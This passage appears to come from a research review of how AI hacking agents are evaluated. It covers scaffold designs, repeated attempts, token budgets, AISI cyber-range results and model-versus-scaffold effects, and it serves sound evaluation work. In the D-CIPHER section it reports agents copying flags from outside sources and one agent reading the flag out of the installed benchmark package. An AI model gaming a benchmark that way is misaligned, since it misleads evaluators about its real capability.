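| Three independent workers | Each works alone as above; the scaffold keeps the best result | 64.2% | 9.2 cents |
| Three agents that vote | The flaw with the most votes, then the runner-up | 45.8% | 9.7 cents |
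| Central planner | Only the planner's first choice | 36.7% | 4.2 cents |
| Two branches | The planner's first choice and one alternative | 51.7% | 8.0 cents |

The only design that clearly beat the single agent was the one whose workers did not communicate. Its workers were near copies of the single agent, so it amounts to running that agent three times and keeping the best result, at about three times the cost. David and Gervais describe the budgets as matched, which is true of the limits on each run but not of the actual spending. They did not give the single agent three attempts, which would probably have brought it close to 64% and eliminated the advantage of having several workers.

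The central planner listed likely flaws, but it did poorly because the scaffold tested only the first and discarded the rest. The single agent could work through its whole list. The comparison therefore shows that discarding alternatives hurts performance. A central planner that could return to its list after a failure might do much better.

Extra workers helped most when the agent had no source code. In that setting, three workers beat one by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 33), compared with 7 points (0 to 15) when the source code was available. An agent that can read the code usually finds the flaw on its first try, so a second or third worker adds less.

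The study also measures how much source code helps, which the searches of real software could not do. Access to the code raised the success rate from 61% to 88% on web services and from 5% to 46% on compiled programs, a larger effect than any change in design had. The effect may be smaller for real software, since none of these programs was longer than 44 lines and an agent could read one in full.

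Their small size also limits what the study can show about dividing work. A run took two and a half minutes on average, so context rarely grew long enough to cause problems. The results suggest that coordination isn't worthwhile on short tasks, but they don't contradict the gains that Incalmo and ARTEMIS made on networks.

Research outside security has more directly compared single agents with multiple agents on equal budgets. According to a review by David and Gervais, Tran and Kiela found in 2026 that some apparent gains from multiple agents vanished when a single agent could spend as many tokens on reasoning. Another study in the review found that a strong single agent could match many teams of agents that share one model. These studies used reasoning and coding tasks, where an agent doesn't have to keep track of captured machines or stolen passwords.

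### D-CIPHER against a single agent

The developers of most scaffolds in this section also tested them, but Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) built neither of the agents they compared in *CTFusion*. They ran D-CIPHER and EnIGMA, the single agent with interactive tools, on five live competitions in 2025 and on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench. Each agent used the same three models and had three attempts per task, with a limit of about $3 per attempt.

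EnIGMA did better than D-CIPHER, which Lee and colleagues describe as an improvement on it. Averaged over the models, EnIGMA solved 16.3% of the NYU tasks compared with D-CIPHER's 12.6%, and 7.2% of the live tasks compared with 5.3%. GPT-4.1 accounts for most of the lead in the live competitions, where it solved 9.7% of the tasks with EnIGMA and 5.1% with D-CIPHER. The two agents tied when running Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

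The planner and executors may not have caused D-CIPHER's lower scores. D-CIPHER had more technical failures during the runs, and EnIGMA may have benefited more from its tools than from its simpler structure. EnIGMA also used up its budget more often, so it may have spent more under the same limit. Still, the result does not support the idea that adding a planner and executors improves performance at a fixed cost.

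The live competitions also provide a check on memorised answers, because their tasks were new. Both agents' solve rates on the live tasks were less than half their rates on the NYU tasks. Lee and colleagues could not tell how much of the drop came from memorisation rather than differences in difficulty. But EnIGMA still led on average, so old solutions in the training data are unlikely to be the only reason for its lead.

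Adding a web search tool raised D-CIPHER's score on the NYU tasks from 12.6% to 24.1%, because the agent could look up answers. In the logs, it copied a flag from an outside source in 63 cases and followed a published solution in 8. One agent installed the benchmark's package and read the flag from it. An evaluator who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the tool almost doubled the agent's ability.

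### Combining different scaffolds

In May 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues claimed that no single scaffold is best for hacking and that a combination of different scaffolds beats any one alone. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, the model they used throughout. They ran it on 33 Cybench tasks in Codex, Claude Code, and two scaffolds of their own, CAI and GCAI. They then ran all four in parallel, first without communication and then with a shared file where agents could leave notes for one another.

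| Arrangement | Tasks solved, of 33 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 |
| Solved by at least one of the four | 17 | $8,841 |
| Four in parallel, no communication | 17 | $7,322 |
| Four in parallel, shared notes | 19 | $5,480 |

The rise from 15 to 17 is weak evidence that different scaffolds complement one another. Each scaffold ran only once, and a second run of the same scaffold would also have solved some new tasks. In Dhakal and colleagues' tests, two passes with Codex's default prompt together solved 16% more tasks than either did alone, slightly more than the 13% gain from combining four different scaffolds here. In a separate test with three attempts per task and different limits, alias2-mini solved 16 of the same 33 tasks.

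Shared notes may have had little to do with the further rise to 19, which is the main evidence that they help. The team lists five newly solved tasks compared with the parallel run without communication, but CAI solved three of them without ever reading or writing a note. The counts are also inconsistent. The team reports only one lost task, which would make the total 21, not 19. An appendix gives 29 as the number of tasks solved by at least one of the four scaffolds, while the main text gives 17.

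Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues took a first look at other ways for the agents to communicate, and the results suggested that coordination in a team using a single model was "largely nominal". They expect more from teams that combine different models, because scaffolds that share a model share the gaps in its knowledge.

The study also cannot show that four scaffolds are a better use of money than one scaffold with more attempts. The run with shared notes cost about as much as three passes with Codex, which on its own had solved 15 tasks for $1,713, but the study does not include those three passes for comparison.

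## Repeated attempts and token budgets

An evaluator with more money to spend on a hacking test can give the agent more attempts at each task or let each attempt run longer. More attempts help when the agent succeeds only some of the time, and longer attempts help when it runs out of tokens before finishing. The standard measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds.

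### Estimating pass@k

If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

An evaluator doesn't know $p$. They have only the results of $n$ runs, of which $c$ succeeded. The obvious estimate puts $c/n$ in place of $p$, but it is too low on average, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). That paper uses a different estimator:

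$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If we pick $k$ of the $n$ runs at random, without repeats, there are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible picks, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the share of picks in which every attempt failed. It is right on average because any particular set of $k$ runs fails completely with probability $(1-p)^k$.

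Suppose an agent succeeds in 4 of 16 runs. There are 1,820 ways to pick four of those runs, and in 495 of them all four runs are failures. The estimate of pass@4 is $1 - 495/1820$, or about 73%. Putting 25% into the simple formula gives 68%.

The estimator needs at least $k$ runs, and it is very noisy when $k$ is close to $n$. With five runs, the estimate of pass@5 is 100% if any run succeeded and 0% if none did. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time will fail all five runs 59% of the time, and the evaluator will then record the task as unsolved.

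### Why a suite's average cannot be extrapolated

The formula $1-(1-p)^k$ holds for a single task but not for the average score on a set of tasks, because retries add little on tasks the agent nearly always solves and raise the score only slowly on tasks it nearly always fails.

Suppose an agent solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 50%. Its pass@2 is 59%, the average of 99% on the easy tasks and 19% on the hard ones. Assuming a 50% success rate on every task would give a pass@2 of 75%, which is too high. The error was larger in Palisade Research's test of GPT-4o. Under the same assumption, ten attempts would have raised the agent's score from about 30% to 97%, but it reached only 50%.

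Rankings can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares success rates of 0.1%, 70% and 90% on three problems with rates of 5%, 10% and 25%. The first set has the higher pass@1, 53% to 13%. With 50 attempts, the first reaches only 68% and the second reaches 97%, because the hardest problem in the first set is almost never solved.

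*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how such averages change over many attempts. The failure rate on each task falls exponentially, but the average can fall much more slowly if the set contains enough very hard tasks. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the average failure rate after $k$ attempts is $1/(k+1)$, which is 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. More generally, if the density of tasks with a success rate near $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ as $p$ approaches zero, the average failure rate eventually falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$.

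Evaluators can therefore forecast better by estimating how success rates are distributed across the tasks and calculating pass@k from that distribution, instead of extending a line through the averages. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this cut the error in the estimate of $b$ about tenfold on synthetic data. The forecast still depends on the hardest tasks, and a small number of runs provides the least information about them.

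### When an attacker can retry

Pass@k is a suitable measure for an attacker who can recognise a success and loses only tokens by failing. For example, someone looking for a flaw in a program they have downloaded can crash their own copy a thousand times without anyone noticing. An attacker trying to crack stolen password hashes on their own machine can also fail repeatedly without being noticed.

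Attempts against a live system leave traces. A wrong password can lock an account, a faulty exploit can crash the service, and a noisy scan can alert the security staff, who may then close the hole the attacker was about to use. Suppose that each failed attempt has a chance $d$ of ending the attack for good. The chance of success within $k$ attempts is then

$$P = p\,\frac{1-q^k}{1-q}, \qquad q=(1-p)(1-d)$$

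An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts if failures never end the attack. If each failure has a 20% chance of ending the attack, the figure drops to 34%, and unlimited attempts would raise it only to 36%. If each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attack, the agent's overall chance of success is 18%.

Many attacks combine both situations. An attacker may develop an exploit on a private copy, where failed attempts have little consequence, and then use it once on the real target. An attacker who will accept any victim can also move to another company after a failure, so being detected by one victim is only a small setback.

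Most hacking tests let agents retry without penalty. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the cyber ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise agents for actions that would trigger a security alert. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests probably now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more to build, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

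### How a longer attempt uses its tokens

A token budget usually counts everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. In a long attempt, the model uses most of the budget rereading the history at each turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a budget of 2.5 million allows about 70 turns, while a budget 20 times larger, 50 million, allows about 315, only four and a half times as many.

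By then the history would also be too long for many models. After 315 turns it would contain 315,000 tokens, and some of the models in AISI's tests can read only 200,000 at once. Context compaction deals with both problems. When the history reaches a set length, the model summarizes the earlier work, and the scaffold replaces the old turns with the summary.

In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens. With that threshold, if each summary in the example above were 10,000 tokens long, every further 120 turns would use about 8.5 million tokens, and 50 million would be enough for roughly 700 turns.

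The agent can spend the extra turns on new steps, or on planning, checking its work and recovering from mistakes. But compaction can lose details and preserve mistakes, as can the summaries that agents in a team pass to one another. McFadyen and colleagues used compaction throughout their main experiment, so their results don't show how much it helps.

### AISI's tests of larger budgets

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that standard budgets had become too small for recent models. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

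Older models gained from larger budgets too, but their scores levelled off sooner. Newer ones could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. But the older and newer models ran in the same type of scaffold, so the difference between them probably comes from the models.

AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. It gives the illustrative example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, another 25 points would require 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

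These results don't show that one long attempt is better than several short ones. In AISI's illustration, the 50 million tokens would also cover 25 attempts of 2 million each. The average score per attempt would be 5% whether the model had a 5% chance on every task or always solved 5% of the tasks and never solved the others. In the first case, 25 attempts would solve 72% of the tasks, while in the second they would still solve 5%. AISI adds that it made too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, so some of the late successes might have come earlier in other runs.

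In June, McFadyen and colleagues extended the work to 12 models and seven benchmarks, although only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ran on all seven. They combined three interventions: larger token budgets, context compaction and repeated submission, which let an agent submit another answer after a wrong one. Six models attempted five benchmarks outside hacking, both with and without being told whether an answer was right. The gains over the usual budgets, averaged across models and both feedback conditions, varied widely:

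| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

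The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already generous. AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on both rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times larger hardly helped. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. Agents can usually do this in hacking tasks.

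For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's earlier results on 71 CTF tasks and on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network. All ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit on the CTF tasks, and three of five were still improving at 100 million tokens on the range.

A model counts as "still improving" if, over the last doubling of the token budget, its score rose at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. This standard is lenient, because with 71 tasks and five runs each, two late successes out of 355 runs would be enough to meet it. The finding supports the claim that 50 million tokens is not a ceiling, but a model can meet the standard and have very little left to gain.

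The researchers also compared the oldest model with the newest, released about a year later. The estimated chance that a model could solve a CTF task of average difficulty at least twice in five runs rose by 49 percentage points. On the tasks it could solve, its success rate rose by 22 points and it wrote about three-quarters fewer tokens per solution. The researchers conclude that progress in general has come mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. In hacking, efficiency also improved greatly. On the 27 CTF tasks that every model could solve, tokens per solution fell by about 60%.

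AISI's later post reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether a fixed token budget works better as one long attempt or ten short ones, though not on hacking tasks. On TerminalBench, the closest of their benchmarks to hacking, splitting 10 million tokens into ten attempts raised the average score from 65.7% to 72.0%. Splitting helped only once the total budget reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with a single long attempt. If the same holds for hacking, repeated short attempts will become less effective relative to long ones as models improve.

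### Time horizons and cyber ranges

Budgets also affect estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI tracks progress using a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under this cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

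In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI calls the trend uncertain, partly because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and partly because it relied on experts' estimates for nearly two-thirds of all tasks instead of timing people.

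The cap gives every model the same budget, so a larger budget cannot explain a rise in the horizon. AISI also says that without the cap, success rates are so high that it could not calculate horizons. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time.

But the same number of tokens costs more on some models than on others. The cap also hides abilities that appear only in long attempts. GPT-5.5 solved one of the six longest tasks on every attempt without the cap, but not reliably with it.

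In AISI's later post, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because it relies on extending AISI's fitted curve beyond the longest task in the set, which takes 12 hours according to the earlier post.

For models released over the past year, the trend is also about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months at the lower budget, they would double every two and a half months at the higher one.

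The cap has this effect because long tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the time people need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, for 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Tasks that took people ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and it limits newer models more because they are the ones that can solve them. The comparison includes only tasks that some agent solved, and individual tasks vary considerably around the trend.

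AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber ranges, 40 times the limit it uses when estimating time horizons. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, an early version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

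No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed under the cap that AISI uses for time horizons. Completion rates on the range would not have distinguished models that can take over the whole network from models that cannot. The number of steps completed, which AISI also counts, would still have separated them to some extent. The early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

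The effect of budgets above 100 million tokens is less clear. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in seven models released up to February 2026, and the early version of Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version levelled off before the limit, at a high but not perfect average. A larger budget may help little once a model completes most of a range.

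For some older models, AISI's range curves average 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 beyond that. A change in slope at that point may come from the smaller sample.

### Success against spending

Long attempts cost less than you might expect from their token counts. In the study with Irregular, an attempt with AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's attempts cost from under $1 on average for easier tasks to nearly $100 for some of the hardest. McFadyen and colleagues list about $80 as the cost of an attempt at The Last Ones. Evaluations become expensive because attempts are repeated. At $10 per attempt, running 71 tasks five times each costs about $3,550 per model.

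Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This cost is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point on this curve to avoid overspending. A budget set there can be too small for the hardest tasks a model can solve, because some successes come only after the cost per success has started to rise.

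In AISI's illustration, if every attempt used its whole budget, the model would use 40 million tokens per success with the small budget and 167 million with the large one. An attacker who needs to compromise any one of many targets would choose the small budget, but one who needs a particular target might need the large budget.

Both attackers can find their answers on a curve of success against spending, but a single score helps only an attacker whose budget matches the one tested. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) drew such curves for 39 Cybench tasks. It ran each task three times, then checked which attempts would still have succeeded with a limit of 80 US cents. Spending beyond that limit raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 18.8 percentage points and DeepSeek v4 Flash's from 76.1% to 86.4%. GPT-5.5 had the highest final score, 94.1%, but gained only 2.6 points from the extra spending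 because it had already solved most tasks within the limit. It cost $1.16 per solved task.

The agents did not know their spending limits. An agent that knew it had only 80 cents might have tried the cheapest approach first, so taking a longer run and cutting it off at 80 cents afterwards probably understates what an agent can achieve on that budget. Curves can also be flat for reasons unrelated to skill. Claude Fable 5 refused the task in all 117 of its runs, which the researchers counted as failures, and a larger budget would not have changed that.

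*Beyond Success Rate* also argues against focusing on large budgets. Security teams pay for every search and lookup and have many alerts to investigate, so they need to know how well an agent works at a price they can afford. In the paper's tests, agents searched security logs to answer 31 questions about two simulated attacks. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within the range of chance. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 93.9%, and made 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek made 4,450 at the lower limit.

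This is weak evidence that defence in general benefits less from larger budgets. It comes from one public dataset released in 2017, and three of the models earned at least half the points without any tools, probably because they had memorised some of the answers. A larger budget helps little when an agent has already memorised the answer.

Most attackers also have limited budgets, so a score that required 100 million tokens may be a poor guide to what they can do. But at $10 to $80 an attempt, cost alone would stop few people who wanted to break into a particular company. Cost matters more to those who must repeat the work thousands of times, such as a security team with a queue of alerts or a criminal searching for easy victims. Prices per token have also been falling, so an attack that is too expensive for most criminals today may become affordable.

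These arguments favour reporting the whole curve, including scores at small budgets, over choosing a single small or large budget. But 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked across their seven benchmarks gave no token budget at all, so readers cannot tell whether a low score came from a weak model or an early cut-off.

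## Separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's

Even publications that state their budgets usually differ in both model and scaffold. *AWE* (2026), for example, compares its own web-hacking agent with MAPTA, an earlier one, on the 104 tasks of the XBOW benchmark. AWE solved 54 tasks and MAPTA 80, but AWE ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and MAPTA on GPT-5. In a table of models against scaffolds, the two results fill only half the cells:

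| Model | AWE | MAPTA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.9% | No result |
| GPT-5 | No result | 76.9% |

### Main effects and interactions

Suppose somebody ran all four combinations. Let $y_{1A}$ be the score of model 1 in scaffold A, $y_{2A}$ the score of model 2 in the same scaffold, and so on. The main effect of the model, $E_M$, is the average change from switching models, and the main effect of the scaffold, $E_S$, is the average change from switching scaffolds:

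$$E_M = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y_{2A}-y_{1A})+(y_{2B}-y_{1B})\right]$$

$$E_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(y_{1B}-y_{1A})+(y_{2B}-y_{2A})\right]$$

The interaction is the difference between what scaffold B adds to model 2 and what it adds to model 1:

$$I = (y_{2B}-y_{2A})-(y_{1B}-y_{1A})$$

The two main effects add up to $y_{2B}-y_{1A}$, the difference between the two published systems, because the other terms cancel. For AWE and MAPTA, that sum is 25 points, but we can't tell from the published scores how to divide it. GPT-5 could account for all 25 points if the two scaffolds are equally good, or it could add 35 points while MAPTA's design lowers the score by 10.

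Deng and colleagues filled in a complete table when they tested five older hacking agents on XBOW with four models each. The scores are the best of three trials:

| Scaffold | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 36% | 39% | 42% | 36.0% |
| AutoPT | 28% | 35% | 37% | 40% | 35.0% |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 42% | 46% | 49% | 42.8% |
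| VulnBot | 39% | 44% | 46% | 45% | 43.5% |
| Cochise | 34% | 39% | 39% | 43% | 38.8% |
| Average | 32.4% | 39.2% | 41.4% | 43.8% | |

The model averages span 11.4 points and the scaffold averages 8.5, so in this set the two mattered about equally.

The table also shows an interaction, in that the better agent depended on the model. VulnBot beat PentestAgent by 5 points with GPT-4o but lost to it by 4 points with GPT-5. Averaged across the two models, VulnBot led by only half a point, whereas switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 moved the gap 9 points in PentestAgent's favour. A buyer who chose VulnBot for its GPT-4o results would have had the weaker agent after upgrading to GPT-5. Some of the reversal may be noise, since scores in the same study varied by 2 to 3 points between trials.

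The model and scaffold interact because the usefulness of each scaffold part depends on what the model can do. The original PentestGPT summarizes output to save space in the context, which matters less for a model that can read far more text at once. Project Naptime's tools, by contrast, helped the stronger GPT-4 Turbo greatly and GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly at all. A scaffold's benefit can therefore shrink or grow with the next model, so measuring it requires a new test.

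### A plain coding agent as the baseline

Dhakal and colleagues proposed a cheaper check than a complete table. Whenever someone publishes a specialised scaffold, an evaluator runs a plain coding agent with the same model and subtracts its score:

$$\Delta_s = P_s - C_s$$

Here $P_s$ is the published score of scaffold $s$ and $C_s$ is the plain agent's score. They call the difference the architecture residual.

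They chose coding agents because much of web hacking is programming. An agent can send requests from a script, try variations of an input in a loop, and keep a password in a variable. It can do all this without a special planner or memory module.

To choose a baseline, Dhakal and colleagues ran three open-source coding agents (Codex, OpenCode and Pi) twice each on all 104 tasks. Every run used GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort on a Kali Linux machine, with fresh flags and a limit of 75 cents per task.

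| Agent | First pass | Second pass | Solved in both | Solved in either | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 59 | 81 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 44 | 67 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 39 | 65 | $12.00 |

Codex's lead in the first pass is probably real. McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed, gives p-values of 0.015 against OpenCode and 0.023 against Pi.

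But Codex also cost more than twice as much, because the other two stopped earlier on many of the tasks they failed. Two passes with OpenCode cost about $24 and together solved 67 tasks, while a single pass with Codex cost about $28 and solved 70. At similar spending, Codex therefore solved only 3 more tasks than OpenCode and 5 more than Pi.

Codex may also have an advantage because OpenAI makes both the agent and the model. The three agents could rank differently with models from other companies.

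### The residuals for MAPTA and PentestGPT v2

Dhakal and colleagues then compared Codex with two specialised scaffolds, using the same model as each published result:

| Scaffold | Model | Published score | Codex, average of two passes | Residual | Codex, either pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | +9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT v2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | +5.2 points | 88.5% |

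Both specialised scaffolds beat an average pass with Codex. Security prompts had not raised Codex's score, so better instructions alone probably don't explain the residuals.

The size of a residual depends heavily on which plain agent is the baseline. MAPTA's residual would have been 23.5 points if Dhakal and colleagues had used OpenCode, and 26.9 if they had used Pi. They made the cautious choice by using the strongest of the three plain agents, but an even stronger one might reduce the residual further.

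The 9.6 points are also not evidence that using several agents helps. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes MAPTA as having a coordinator that plans, sandbox agents that carry out tasks, and a validation agent that confirms suspected flaws by exploiting them. But on XBOW, David and Gervais ran only the coordinator and accepted the flag as proof, because they considered a single agent sufficient for such fairly simple websites.

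Several other conditions differed. MAPTA used GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, whereas Codex used medium. MAPTA also received a description of each task, which occasionally hinted at the flaw, while Dhakal and colleagues mention giving their agents only the site's address. Both differences favour MAPTA. The operating system favours Codex, because MAPTA worked on Ubuntu, where agents scored 9.5 points lower than on Kali in the factorial study of NYU CTF Bench. Each team had also repaired around 40 outdated test websites, so their agents did not attack identical copies.

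The comparison with PentestGPT v2 sets its best result from three trials, 85%, against Codex's average of 79.8%. Deng and colleagues report an average of 83% for PentestGPT v2, which lowers the residual from 5.2 points to about 3. Dhakal and colleagues propose that two systems are practically comparable if the residual is up to 5 points, and that the architecture may help if it is 5 to 15 points. The correction would move PentestGPT v2 from the second category to the first. But Dhakal and colleagues give no derivation for these cut-offs, so the estimate's uncertainty matters more than its category.

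A residual can also hide opposite results on different kinds of task. On template injection, where a website runs part of a visitor's input as code while building a page, MAPTA solved 11 of 13 tasks and the plain agent, Codex with GPT-5, averaged 6.5. On cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers, Codex did better, averaging 16.5 of 23 tasks to MAPTA's 13.

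### How much one pass can mislead

Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in each of two passes, but only 59 of them were the same. In the second pass, it solved 11 of the 34 tasks it had failed in the first. If an evaluator had used the first pass to list the tasks this agent could not solve, about a third of the list would have been wrong.

Totals can move as well. Pi's first pass put it one task ahead of OpenCode, and its second put it eight behind.

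Codex's 22 reversals with GPT-5 also allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty in the residuals. The same calculation as for the security prompts gives a standard error of 3.3 tasks for one pass and 2.3 for the average of two. MAPTA attempted each task once, and if its results vary as much as Codex's, the 95% confidence interval for its residual is about 2 to 17 points. The interval for PentestGPT v2, based on its average score and the reported spread of its trials, is about −2 to 8 points. MAPTA therefore probably did better than Codex under these conditions, but PentestGPT v2 may not have.

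Codex comes out ahead of both when tasks solved in either pass are counted. It solved 81 with GPT-5, one more than MAPTA, and 92 with GPT-5.2. However, its two passes with GPT-5 cost about $55, compared with $21 for MAPTA's single pass, and a second MAPTA pass would probably have solved some new tasks too. The combined counts show that retrying a plain agent can cover as many tasks as a specialised one, but they don't eliminate the residuals.

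MAPTA was also cheaper, at 21 cents per task compared with 27 for Codex. Dhakal and colleagues attribute this to a design that wastes less effort. David and Gervais report that MAPTA's median cost was 7 cents for a solved task and 36 cents for a failed one, although Dhakal and colleagues say that MAPTA does not publish these costs separately. Codex's averages were 15 and 51 cents. Because failed tasks cost far more than solved ones in both systems, some of MAPTA's saving may come from failing less often.

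### Newer models in the same scaffold

To measure the model's effect, Dhakal and colleagues kept Codex and its default prompt and changed only the model and the spending limit:

| Model | Average | Solved in either | First pass | Second pass | Cost per pass | Limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 81 | 70 | 70 | $27.71 | $0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 92 | 84 | 82 | $50.49 | $1.50 |
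| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 99 | 96 | 96 | $69.53 | $5.00 |

Each new model added 12.5 points, more than either residual. On template injection, where MAPTA had its large lead with 85% on GPT-5, Codex rose from 50% with GPT-5 to 81% with GPT-5.2 and 92% with GPT-5.5. Results also became more consistent. With GPT-5, 22 tasks had different results between passes, compared with 18 for GPT-5.2 and 6 for GPT-5.5.

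The higher spending limits account for some of the improvement. To measure their effect, Dhakal and colleagues counted only the solutions that had cost less than the older models' limits. GPT-5.5 still solved 89 tasks for up to 75 cents and 93 for up to $1.50. It is unclear from the paper whether these counts cover a single pass or both combined. If they cover a single pass, the comparable counts are about 70 for GPT-5 and 83 for GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 keeps most of its lead. If they cover both passes, the comparable counts are 81 and 92, and its lead over GPT-5.2 nearly disappears.

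Token counts support the idea that the model itself improved. GPT-5.5 used 103 million tokens over its two passes, compared with 289 million for GPT-5.2 and 184 million for GPT-5. It costs more because each of its tokens is more expensive. Its median run took 54 seconds, compared with 165 for GPT-5.

A model can remember how a public task works even if the flag is new. Newer models may have seen more discussion of XBOW in training, which would inflate the measured effect of the model. The experiment also had two smaller flaws. The live limit for GPT-5.2 relied on a placeholder price, and Dhakal and colleagues tested the models one after another instead of in random order.

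They point out that Codex with GPT-5.5 also beat PentestGPT v2's best result, 91% with Claude Opus 4.5. They acknowledge that this comparison isolates the scaffold no better than AWE's comparison with MAPTA, since the models differ again. It does show that a new model can quickly overtake a specialised scaffold's best score.

### Claude Code and purpose-built designs

In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) compared a plain coding agent with three of their own designs on 30 XBOW tasks. They had solved all 30 by hand so they could see where each agent went wrong.

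The simplest design was a single "executor" with two tools, one for commands and one for Python scripts. The second added an evaluator, which read the executor's reason for each command and could block the command up to three times. The third also had a planner, which explored the site first and wrote a plan for the executor and evaluator to follow. Each design ran three times per task, while Claude Code ran only once per task because of usage limits.

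| Design | Model | Solved at least once | Average per run | Solved in all three runs | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | GPT-4.1 | 9 | Not reported | Not reported | $1.43 |
| Executor | GPT-5 | 19 | 15.0 | 12 | $0.90 |
| Executor and evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 | 16.7 | 14 | $0.64 |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 | 17.7 | 16 | $0.59 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 19 (one run) | Not tested | $1.26 |

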